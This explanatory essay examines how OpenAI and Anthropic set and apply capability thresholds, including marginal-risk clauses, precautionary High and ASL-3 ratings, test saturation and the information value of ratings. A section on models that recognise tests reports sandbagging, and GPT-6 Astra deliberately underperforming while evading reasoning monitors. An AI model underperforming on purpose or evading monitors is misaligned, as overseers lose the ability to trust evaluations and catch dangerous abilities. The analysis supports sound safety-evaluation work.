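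OpenAI keeps its 2021 baseline for the biological rating, but competitors can affect how the company responds to that rating. A clause headed "Marginal risk" lets it relax its safeguards when a competitor is less careful. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the competitor has a High or Critical system without comparable protections, and it must announce the change. The change must not meaningfully raise overall risk. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and share information to show that they are.

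The reasoning is that an attacker who can already get help from one company's model gains little from another's. GovAI found similar provisions in some other companies' frameworks. OpenAI's version also applies when the other company has developed such a system but not released it. The reasoning doesn't support this, because a model that nobody outside a company can use doesn't help attackers. OpenAI would have to rely on its overall-risk condition to rule out lowering its safeguards in that case. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore the safeguards if the competitor later fixes or withdraws its model.

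Competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk already created by other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are good enough. OpenAI doesn't attach the conditions about public acknowledgement and staying ahead to this ordinary review.

*Marginal risk is BS*, a forum essay, rejects this way of thinking. It compares AI developers with laboratories doing dangerous virus research, and imagines one with a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. The arithmetic supports the essay on accidents. If ten laboratories each run an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one pandemic in a month is about 9.6%. An eleventh laboratory raises it to about 10.5%, adding almost as much risk as it would if it were the only one.

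A model that might escape its developer's control is like one of these laboratories, because another company's unsafe model doesn't make it any safer. The argument for lowering safeguards is stronger for misuse, since someone planning an attack may have little use for a second assistant as good as the first. OpenAI's clause covers all its rated categories, including AI self-improvement, where that argument is much weaker.

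Critics of OpenAI's framework disagree about the clause. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) objects that OpenAI considers competition only as a reason to tolerate more danger. It argues that this supports the prediction that developers will race to the bottom on safety unless governments regulate them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the clause is good overall, because it is better for a company to have to announce weaker safeguards than to weaken them quietly. But it also expresses doubt that OpenAI will stay more protective than its competitors.

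### From a tolerated risk to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose that companies derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A company first decides how much risk it will accept. It then builds risk models, which trace the steps from an AI model's abilities to an eventual harm. Using these, it looks for the point at which those abilities would push the risk over its limit, and sets its capability threshold there.

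A company that sets its capability thresholds directly may unintentionally tolerate far more risk in cybersecurity than in biology, and then put its safety effort in the wrong place. It can avoid this by first setting risk limits for both in the same unit, such as expected deaths. Setting the limits early also makes it harder for the company to respond to an inconvenient estimate by deciding that the risk is acceptable after all.

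An invented example shows the calculation. Suppose that people around the world make 10 attempts a year at a certain kind of attack, and that each has a 0.1% chance of success with existing tools. The expected number of successful attacks is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 a year, or one a century. Suppose also that the company will tolerate at most 0.02 extra attacks a year because of its model. The total may then rise to 0.03 a year, which for 10 attempts means a 0.3% chance of success each. More generally:

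highest permitted chance = existing chance + (tolerated extra attacks ÷ number of attempts)

The limit therefore allows the model to triple an attacker's chance of success. But the company can only estimate how many attempts there will be. Koessler and colleagues point out that governments, not companies, have the intelligence on how many malicious actors there are and what they want. If the estimate of 10 is too high or too low by a factor of ten, the limit changes greatly.

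| Attempts per year | Successful attacks per year without the model | Highest permitted chance of success with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.12% |

The company can tolerate a model that makes success 21 times as likely if there is one attempt a year, but only 1.2 times as likely if there are 100. If it sets its limit at a 0.3% chance of success per attempt and there turn out to be 100 attempts, it permits 0.2 extra attacks a year, ten times what it meant to tolerate. The model could also lead more people to try. If it doubled the number of attempts from 10 to 20, the limit would have to fall to 0.15%.

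The company still has to turn a 0.3% chance of success into an ability that testers can recognise. OpenAI divides the making and use of a biological weapon into five stages for testing: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. If an attacker must succeed at all five and has an independent 25% chance at each, the overall chance is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. A model could raise that to about 0.3% by increasing the chance at one stage to 75%, or at every stage to 31%. Testers would notice the first model much more easily, and a threshold that describes one impressive ability could miss the second.

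#### Objections to starting from risk

The table illustrates why Koessler and colleagues regard unreliable estimates as the main objection to their proposal. There have been few incidents to learn from, the worst events are rare, and researchers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform where capability thresholds are set, but not to dictate it. A company with good reason to distrust an estimate could reasonably leave a threshold where it is.

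People also object that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its makers to foresee or answer for all the consequences. Koessler and colleagues accept this but think regulators can limit which harms count, for example to large-scale harm from a single event where there is no other business to hold responsible. They also suggest asking separate assessors about separate stages of an attack. An assessor who sees only one stage would find it difficult to steer the overall estimate, which makes it harder for a company to produce a conveniently low one.

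Someone has to decide how much risk to tolerate, which involves judging how much a human life is worth and how cautious to be under uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies already make these decisions implicitly every time they release a model. They think regulators have the most legitimate claim to make them.

A limit as strict as those in other industries might leave no workable capability threshold for AI. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. If the attack in the example would kill 1,000 people, the tolerated 0.02 a year is 20,000 times higher than even the loosest of those limits. Under that limit, the model could raise the chance of success per attempt by only 1 in 10 million, too little for any practical test to detect. The comparison is somewhat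 unfair, because the survey covers such things as tunnels and the transport of dangerous goods, while an AI model can contribute to harm anywhere in the world.

Developers have not solved the problem since. According to Ziosi and colleagues, they still mostly use capabilities as a stand-in when judging whether a risk is acceptable, and often neglect outside conditions such as who the attackers are. Because their safeguards aren't tied to a concrete accident or attack, developers find it harder to justify them or decide how strong they should be. Ziosi and colleagues also doubt that capability thresholds suit harms that performance tests don't reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) likewise found no clear methods for defining acceptable risk or linking capabilities to it.

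A company can allow for some of this uncertainty with a safety margin. In the example, if it can't tell whether to expect 10 attempts a year or 100, it can use the limit of 0.12% instead of 0.3%. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave such margins out, even though the EU's Code of Practice calls for them. Under the Code, the margin should cover abilities that testers failed to bring out, improvements after testing, and safeguards that people get around.

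Rapid progress is another reason for a margin. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports two models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into practice systems. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. A company that draws a line just above its current model's abilities might have very little time to prepare before the next model crosses it.

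### Would two assessors agree?

Even a well-placed threshold is of limited use if people interpret it differently. For a High rating in biology, OpenAI requires that a model be able to give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", enough for them to create a known threat. "Counterfactual" means beyond what they could do with the tools of 2021.

In a hypothetical trial, 5 of 100 novices complete a relevant laboratory task with those older tools, and 10 of 100 complete it with the model. One assessor might call the help meaningful because the success rate doubled, while another might not because 90 of the 100 people with the model still failed, and both would be using the word correctly. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the same complaint, that it isn't clear whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them.

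"Novice" is a little better defined. OpenAI uses it to mean anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which could still describe both a first-year chemistry student and an experienced laboratory technician. A model might help the technician a great deal and the student not at all, so the result could depend on whom the testers recruit.

In cybersecurity, two assessors could disagree about which targets are "reasonably hardened" and which flaws are "operationally relevant". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises a greater concern about the word "automating". A model might make human attackers vastly more effective well before it can do the work by itself, and such a model might not meet the definition of High.

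OpenAI's descriptions of the High level vary. In its article on cyber resilience, one way for a model to reach High is to be able to develop working zero-day remote exploits. The Preparedness Framework mentions zero-day exploits in its definition of Critical, and its definition of High refers only to operationally relevant vulnerabilities. An assessor using the framework could therefore rate a model High if it automatically finds and exploits known flaws left unpatched on many systems, even though this wouldn't meet the article's zero-day test.

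OpenAI applied its Critical definition to Astra. A model can meet the definition in two ways, one of which is to build working zero-day exploits of every severity against "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help. OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many". If a model succeeded against 5 of the 50 systems in a test, one assessor might accept 5 as enough and another might want most of the 50.

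When it announced the rating, OpenAI said that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This is looser than the definition of Critical, because it allows a person to guide some of the steps, doesn't require the systems to be critical ones, and omits the requirement to cover all severity levels. OpenAI was summarising for a general audience, so the difference doesn't show that it applied a weaker test. But someone who read only the announcement would think Critical is less demanding than its definition makes it.

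More precise wording can delay recognition that a model has reached a level. The clearest example is the Critical level for AI self-improvement, which OpenAI offers two ways to recognise. The first, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator, is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", and assessors could argue at length about whether a model is one. The second, which it calls a lagging indicator, is an improvement as large as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model, achieved in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustained for several months. Assessors could check most of this by measuring elapsed time, although they would still have to agree on which improvements are large enough. By the time they could confirm it, the dangerous acceleration would have been under way for months.

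Exact lines are also easier to game. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may exploit the thresholds and definitions in classification schemes to reduce their regulatory burden. A developer has less need to game a vague line, because it interprets the wording itself. Ziosi and colleagues think more consistent criteria would help outsiders understand developers' choices. They contrast AI with American aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than each company, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

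OpenAI leaves the most room for judgement after a High rating, when safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the phrase could apply to any dangerous level of capability and doesn't specify how sure OpenAI has to be. Two assessors could agree on every test result and on the rating, but disagree about releasing the model because one would accept a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of disaster and the other only 1 in a million.

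## How is a model placed in a level when the evidence is uncertain?

Assessors may agree on what a threshold means and still not know whether a model has reached it. No company can test a biological threshold by letting novices try to make a weapon, so assessors rely on substitutes such as exam questions, simulated tasks and expert opinion.

### How OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent

On July 17, 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and use a computer to do long tasks. The company had to decide whether the model was High in biology, and the evidence was far from clear.

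Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI first tries to match what a determined attacker could get out of a model. Staff use the strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a variant of the model that almost never refuses. If the company plans to publish the weights, staff should also try retraining the model, since attackers could do the same.

OpenAI staff run automated tests, which they can repeat for every new model. For each test, they choose an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score at which the model may have reached a level. The biology scores in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) were mixed.

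| Automated test | ChatGPT agent's score | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 350 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments | Above 40%, but no higher than earlier models | 40% on average |
| 108 questions on correcting laboratory protocols | The highest of any model tested, but below 42% | 42% for the median expert |
| Questions on practical know-how that is hard to find in print | Between 63% and 80% | 63% at the 80th percentile of experts with PhDs, 80% for the experts' consensus |

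In the virology test, even the much older GPT-4o beat the human average, so the result was of little help in placing ChatGPT agent.

Staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the model has reached the level, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for what OpenAI calls deep dives, such as laboratory studies or long sessions with experts. If no score reaches its indicative threshold, the group may end its assessment without a deep dive.

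SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested ChatGPT agent on ten very hard questions that depend on searching the scientific literature. The model answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. Both models failed on another kind of hard virology question. Seven other outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that didn't refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience, but that an undergraduate would still need practical skills and judgement. It also made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI's definition of a novice is loose enough to cover both kinds of student, so these findings could support either answer to whether the model substantially helps novices.

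OpenAI fixes some numbers in advance, but the advisory group doesn't have to follow the scores. OpenAI asks it for a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. The group then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership (the chief executive or a delegate), who makes the final decision. The leadership also appoints the group's members and can decide without them.

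In this case the group recommended treating the model as High. OpenAI acknowledged that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is what High means. OpenAI's reason was that its previous models had already been on the verge of High, and a series of improvements that each looked minor could together bring a model to that level. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who was equally unsure about the danger but believed that releasing the model without extensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible".

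Version 2 gives the group a list of options, which isn't meant to be complete and doesn't include treating a model as High without deciding that it is High. By May 2026, OpenAI had described this practice in its governance framework, saying it had treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were, even without direct evidence.

### Why tests can rule a level out but rarely in

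A threshold describes something a person could do in the real world, and most tests cover only part of it. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment, manual skill and persistence as well as correct answers. A model that gets basic questions wrong probably can't guide a novice through the whole process, but even with correct answers the novice may still fail for other reasons.

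Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biological tests of eight developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They too consider a model's poor results a good sign that it adds little risk, but they call good results highly ambiguous. OpenAI also accepts that some of its tests can help show that a model hasn't reached a new threshold, but that passing them doesn't establish that it has.

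Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests, which are designed to show that a model is below a threshold, from rule-in tests, which are designed to show that it is above. Rule-in tests are much harder to run because they usually require trials in which people attempt a task with and without the model. Most of the tests Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, were rule-out tests.

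Rule-out tests work only if the testers get the model to do its best. If a model scores 40%, it may score higher later, when someone finds a better prompt or connects it to a better tool. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound.

A model's best score over many attempts can be much higher than its average. In Anthropic's tests on a set of unusual biology questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average but 0.81 when Anthropic counted the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic thought the average was more realistic, because an attacker wouldn't know which of the 30 answers was right. An attacker who could check the answers would do better than the average.

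During part of SecureBio's testing of ChatGPT agent, the model apparently changed and began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of a long series of searches. OpenAI reports that its scores on the questions it answered this way fell below o3's. A rating based on those scores alone would have been too low for the newer model.

### What a clean result is worth

An invented example shows how much a company can learn from an imperfect test. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is over the line. The test flags 80% of models that are over the line, but also 20% of those that are not. Out of 1,000 such models, the results would be:

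| Test result | Models over the line | Models under the line | Share over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Clean | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |

A flag raises the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 30%, so more than two-thirds of flagged models are not dangerous. A clean result lowers the chance to 2.7%.

Whether 2.7% is low enough depends on how bad each possible mistake is. If the company treats a safe model as dangerous, it pays for unnecessary safeguards and blocks some harmless work, but if it treats a dangerous model as safe, it may contribute to a catastrophe. Suppose the second mistake is 50 times worse than the first, and call the chance that the model is over the line *p*. The expected harm is 50 × *p* if the company treats the model as safe and 1 − *p* if it treats the model as dangerous. These are equal when *p* is 1/51, or about 2%. Above that,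 treating the model as over the line leads to less expected harm.

So the company should apply the stronger safeguards even when the test result is clean. If it did this for all 1,000 models, it would have 900 false alarms, for a total loss of 900. If it trusted the test instead, it would have 180 false alarms and 20 missed models, for a total loss of 180 + (20 × 50) = 1,180.

The company could clear the model with a better test. If the test caught at least 86% of dangerous models, a clean result would bring the chance that the model is dangerous below 2%. A clean result from another test of the same quality would bring it down to 0.7%, but only if the two tests tend to miss different models. Two sets of written questions may well miss the same ones.

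The starting estimate matters too. With the original test, a clean result is enough only if the chance was below about 7% before the test. A company whose earlier models were on the verge of High, as OpenAI's were, starts with a high estimate and needs very good evidence to lower it.

The figure of 50 is also a judgement, and the answer depends on it. A company that thought a miss was only 30 times worse than a false alarm would act only when the probability was above 3.2%, and could release the model with ordinary safeguards after a clean result. Two careful companies could therefore agree about the evidence and still rate the same model differently.

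### Why Anthropic could not clear Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had put a similar rule into its policy before it released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, or else treat the model as having crossed it. The threshold at issue was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that crossed it needed ASL-3 safeguards.

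In the most informative test, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average. Those who could also use Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those who could use Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Both models ran without their safeguards. Access to Opus 4 multiplied the average score by 2.53, and access to Sonnet 4 multiplied it by 1.70.

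Anthropic's analysis set the limit of acceptable risk at an uplift of 2.8 times and the point of significant additional risk at 5 times. Opus 4 was within the limit, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. This was reasonable given how small the groups were. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 percentage points either way for the averages of both the internet-only group and the Opus 4 group. True averages of 20% and 70% would be well within those margins and would put the uplift at 3.5 times, which is above the limit.

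Other evidence suggested that Opus 4 was not so dangerous. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, and writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. On 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat experts on 17, one fewer than Anthropic's previous model and far short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Deloitte's specialists found that the model increased the risk at certain stages of acquiring a weapon but still made errors that would have stopped many people.

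Ho and Berg found the limits hard to interpret. The upper limit was five times the internet-only score of 25%, or 125%. Anthropic hadn't published the range of possible scores, but if participants couldn't score more than 100%, no model could have reached that limit.

Anthropic's decision on Sonnet 4, the smaller model, involved considerable judgement. In two tests of long virology tasks, a score below 50% would rule out ASL-3, a score above 80% would count as evidence for it, and anything in between called for further evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, so the tests did not rule out ASL-3 for either model. Anthropic nevertheless ruled it out for Sonnet 4 based on the evidence as a whole, including the model's weaker results in the trial with people.

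Anthropic had reasons besides the test results for applying stronger protections to Opus 4. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided after its previous release to use them for its next most advanced model, even if it hadn't yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready early and to learn from using them. At release it was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed them, and said it might withdraw them if it didn't.

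Ho and Berg thought the decision was largely justified. They found no strong evidence that such models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but thought the tests were too limited to rule this out. Sceptics stress that amateurs lack hands-on skill and access to well-equipped laboratories, which written tests barely cover. Ho and Berg took these objections seriously but doubted they were enough to dismiss the risk.

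### The safeguards that followed

Both companies concentrated on people who would question a model repeatedly, because making a weapon takes many steps and one answer isn't much use. Anthropic was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably defeat a model's protections across many questions. It added separate AI models that read requests and Claude's answers as they appear and block a narrow range of content, at first only about biological weapons. It also monitored conversations afterwards, paid researchers who reported universal jailbreaks, and let some vetted customers bypass certain blocks.

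Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights, including a requirement that two people authorise access to them. It also began to limit how fast data could leave its secure systems. The weights are so large that copying them out at a low speed would take a long time, which would give staff a chance to notice a theft.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all help with biological weapons and to avoid giving detailed, usable instructions for research that could be used for good or harm. On difficult prompts written by specialists, it gave safe responses 88% of the time, compared with 78% for o4-mini, which OpenAI had not rated High. OpenAI also used two automated monitors, one to pick out conversations about biology and the other to check whether their content was dangerous. It could ban users and, in extreme cases, notify the police.

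On a deliberately hard set of examples, the monitor that checked for danger caught 84% of the harmful content, but about a third of the content it flagged was harmless. OpenAI acknowledged that it would sometimes block safe uses and accepted this trade-off. A precautionary rating can therefore block biologists with legitimate questions, and OpenAI planned a less restricted version for vetted researchers.

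*Risky Business*, from NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and called this an example for other developers to follow. A commentary titled *ChatGPT Agent* pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said whether it had met its own High standard for security, and argued that the standard is so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it. OpenAI did mention additional security controls, but a reader of the system card can check the refusal rates far more easily than how well the weights are protected.

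### One label for "reached" and "not ruled out"

A precautionary rating works well as a trigger for safeguards, because they are in place whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous. It tells readers much less about the model itself, because OpenAI uses the High label both for a model that has demonstrably reached the threshold and for one that it can't show is below it. In the invented example, a company that follows the 2% rule would give the same rating to a model with a 2.7% chance of being over the threshold, one with a 31% chance, and one that is certainly over it.

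In the introduction to the ChatGPT agent system card, OpenAI explained whether it rated the model High because the model met the threshold or because it could not rule that out. It repeated the explanation almost word for word for the reasoning version of GPT-5. But the explanation is easily lost when someone copies the ratings into a table or a headline. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model was Critical in cybersecurity, and in September it said that the model met the threshold, a change that the rating alone would not have shown.

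In 2025, Anthropic's terms distinguished a precaution from a confirmed capability better than OpenAI's did. ASL-3 was by then the name of a set of safeguards, so Anthropic could accurately say that Opus 4 was under ASL-3 protections without implying that it had crossed the capability threshold, though a reader could still misunderstand. OpenAI could do the same by adding "not ruled out" to a precautionary High rating.

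The shared label also makes ratings harder to follow over time. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The report takes this as a sign of heightened concern, and models had improved. But a company's ratings might also move from "below High" to "High" because its tests had become too easy to show that any model was below the threshold.

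OpenAI went further in cybersecurity in December 2025, when Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that the company was planning and evaluating "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels". This is a sensible way to prepare, but it doesn't show that any particular model reached that level. Five months earlier, OpenAI had rated ChatGPT agent below High in cybersecurity because the agent performed about as well as o3 and could not complete either of two simulated attacks unless given part of the solution.

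Outsiders also have to trust the company that did the testing. Ho and Berg note that developers have an incentive to test too little or underreport their findings, since a higher rating brings extra work and delay. They would trust tests by independent bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute more, but these bodies test less often and may not get access to a model before its release. A precautionary High is somewhat reassuring because the company accepted the extra work and delay when it could have argued for a lower rating, whereas a rating below High deserves closer scrutiny.

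### Tests that every model passes

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones. In the extreme case, it flags every model. The company in the invented example would then keep its original estimate of 10%, however carefully it ran the test, and would have to treat the model as over the line. Saturation therefore tends to place models higher than a better test would.

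By the time the two companies made their 2025 decisions, a virology test that Anthropic used could no longer help it decide whether a model was below its threshold. Experts averaged 22.1% on the test, and Anthropic set the threshold at that score. Its previous model had already passed the threshold, although Anthropic had been confident enough to release that model under ASL-2. Ho and Berg did not count the test as saturated, because models were still far from a perfect score. The test could still show which model knew more virology.

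Automatically graded question sets make up a large part of the evidence. Ho and Berg calculated that these sets accounted for around 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They judged that two of the three public sets developers used most were largely saturated by June 2025.

A model can also score high by finding answers on the web or having seen them in training, instead of working them out. OpenAI had previously reported a score of 43% for o3 on the laboratory protocol questions, and the score fell after staff did more to remove such contamination. But an answer from the web is as useful to a real attacker as any other, so contamination matters mainly when testers want to know whether a model could solve a problem with no published solution.

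At the top levels, the concern is new weapons. Anthropic had to rule out the next level, ASL-4, before it could release Opus 4 under ASL-3. One of its tests was a set of unusual biology questions, on which SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score about 10%. Anthropic's previous model had already scored 41%. Opus 4 did only slightly better, but Anthropic did not treat this as strong evidence of safety, because a model can cross an important threshold through a series of small gains without anyone noticing. It relied more on other tests and on expert judgement that the model was still far from ASL-4.

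Treating every doubtful model as over the line would be much more disruptive at these levels. At OpenAI, for example, a Critical rating can halt development. If a false alarm became ten times as harmful and a miss stayed the same, a miss would be only 5 times worse than a false alarm, and acting would be justified only above a 17% chance that the model is over the line. A missed Critical model would probably do more harm as well, so the threshold might not rise that far. But a company that can't rule out the top level has a strong incentive to find the evidence reassuring.

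Harder tests would help, such as laboratory studies that could show whether novices can physically carry out a model's advice. Anthropic found that these studies are slow, and Ho and Berg suggest running them at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, instead of for each release. A short study might still underestimate what a patient attacker could do, and a well-equipped laboratory might make the task easier than it would be in practice.

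### Models that recognise a test

Saturated tests make models look too dangerous to clear. A company may make the opposite error and place a model too low if the model performs worse in a test than it would in ordinary use. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model underperforms strategically.

Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests. They conclude that developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. This can happen even if a model doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because testers learn little about its normal performance if it behaves differently whenever a task looks artificial.

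OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports more direct evidence from the company's own model. Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being noticed by monitors that read its written reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so the experiment shows that it can do this, but not that it usually does. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. Even so, OpenAI said it took the trend seriously and wanted ways to check models that don't depend on reading their reasoning.

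This can change a rating substantially. If the test in the invented example caught only 50% of dangerous models instead of 80%, the chance that a model was over the line despite a clean result would be 6.5% rather than 2.7%. The company might not know that its test had become worse, and would then keep using the 2.7% figure.

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI planned for sandbagging in two ways. Testers could find an elicitation method that overcomes it, or they could take the results they believe to be genuine and assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. Both require testers to suspect sandbagging. If a model can underperform unnoticed, the safest course is to allow for sandbagging in every rating, which would leave even more models in the "not ruled out" group.

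## How much can a rating with three or four levels tell a decision-maker?

Even if testers placed every model in the right level, a scale with only a few levels would limit how much anyone could learn from a rating. Information theorists measure that limit in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

A rating on a scale with four equally common levels carries 2 bits, because it takes two such questions to pick out one level of the four. Ratings carry less when readers can mostly guess them in advance. In general, a rating that turns up with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits. Suppose nine ratings in ten are medium and the rest are low. A medium rating then carries only 0.15 bits and a low one carries 3.32, so the average is:

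(0.9 × 0.15) + (0.1 × 3.32) = 0.47 bits

This average is also the most that the ratings can convey about anything else, including how dangerous the models are. The ratings convey less if some are mistaken, or if one label covers both models known to be over a threshold and models that testers could not confirm were below it.

### What OpenAI's ratings conveyed in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI rated at least eight models on its original four-level scale before it dropped the two lower levels in April 2025.

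| Model | Date | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Cybersecurity | Persuasion | Model autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| o1 | December 2024 | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Operator | January 2025 | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
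| o3-mini | January 2025 | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Deep research | February 2025 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Of these 32 ratings, 15 are low and 17 are medium. OpenAI never used high or critical, so in practice its scale had two levels, and a rating on such a scale can carry at most 1 bit of information.

A reader who knows the category can guess many of the ratings. Persuasion was medium every time, so that rating carried no information. Cybersecurity was low for seven of the eight models, which gives 0.54 bits per rating. The other two categories each split six to two, which gives 0.81 bits. The average over all four categories is 0.54 bits, about a quarter of the 2 bits that four equally common levels would carry. Eight models are a small sample, so one more could change these figures noticeably.

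Some of the ratings also repeated earlier ones. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* carried over GPT-4o's cybersecurity and persuasion ratings to Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, because OpenAI had built it on that model. The December 2024 edition of OpenAI's *o1 System Card* gave o1 the same ratings as o1-preview and o1-mini. For all three, OpenAI set the ratings after safeguards equal to the ratings before safeguards, "to err on the side of caution", so the second score gave no information about what the safeguards had achieved, though it was meant to.

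The most informative entry in the table is deep research's medium rating for cybersecurity, the first that OpenAI had given. Only one of the eight cybersecurity ratings is medium, so it carries 3 bits of information, while each of the seven low ratings carries 0.19 bits.

#### Differences that the labels hid

Models with the same rating could differ a great deal. OpenAI rated o1 medium in biology because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It gave deep research the same rating for the same stated reason, but OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) added that several tests showed the company's models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, which would have raised the rating to high. Someone who read only the ratings would have seen no change in biology between September 2024 and February 2025, and would have missed that OpenAI expected its models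 to cross the next threshold soon.

The low rating in cybersecurity was just as broad. OpenAI gave it to o1, which completed 13% of professional-level hacking challenges when given 12 attempts at each, and to GPT-4.5, which completed 2%, according to OpenAI (2025).

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) described GPT-4o as "borderline medium" for persuasion risk. Deep research was also rated medium, although OpenAI thought it badly suited to mass persuasion because it was slow and expensive to run. A reader who saw only the label "medium" would not know that GPT-4o had barely reached that level, or that OpenAI had this reservation about deep research.

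OpenAI sometimes had more detailed evidence that it could have summarised in a few words. For o1, outside specialists examined 34 attempts to get help with designing new chemical or biological weapons and rated 22 medium and 12 low. OpenAI could have reported "about two-thirds medium, none higher", which is more informative than "medium".

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first to use the new scale, reported only that neither model had reached High in any of the three remaining categories. If OpenAI had used no levels below High from the start, all 32 ratings in the table would have been "not High" and carried no information.

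### When one line is enough

A rating that carries little information can still be valuable if it leads someone to a better decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and prevents a harm of $1 billion. If the harm would otherwise happen with probability *p*, the safeguard saves $1 billion × *p* on average, so it is worth buying when *p* is above 1%.

For this choice, a scale with a single cutoff at 1% is as useful as the exact probability. The company should buy the safeguard whether the probability is 2% or 60%, so it gains nothing by knowing which.

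A level that spans the 1% line is much less useful. Suppose "medium" runs from 0.1% to 10%, and that half of the medium cases have a probability of 0.2% and the other half 5%.

| What the company does | Cost at 0.2% | Cost at 5% | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never buys the safeguard | 2 | 50 | 26 |
| Buys it in every medium case | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Buys it only above 1% | 2 | 10 | 6 |

A company that knows only the label should always buy the safeguard, for 10 per case. If it knew the exact risk in each case, it would pay 6 on average. Adding a second line anywhere between 0.2% and 5% would save the whole difference, but even a hundred extra lines above 5% would save nothing. So the number of levels matters less than whether a line falls near the point where the right decision changes.

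A rating that carries more bits of information can be worth less to a decision-maker. Suppose that 1 model in 100 has a 50% chance of causing the harm and the other 99 have none. The average probability is 0.5%, so a company that can't tell the models apart would buy no safeguards and lose 5 per model on average. A rating that identifies the dangerous model carries only 0.08 bits, but it cuts the average cost to 0.1. Sorting the 99 harmless models into two equal groups would provide about 1 bit but have no value.

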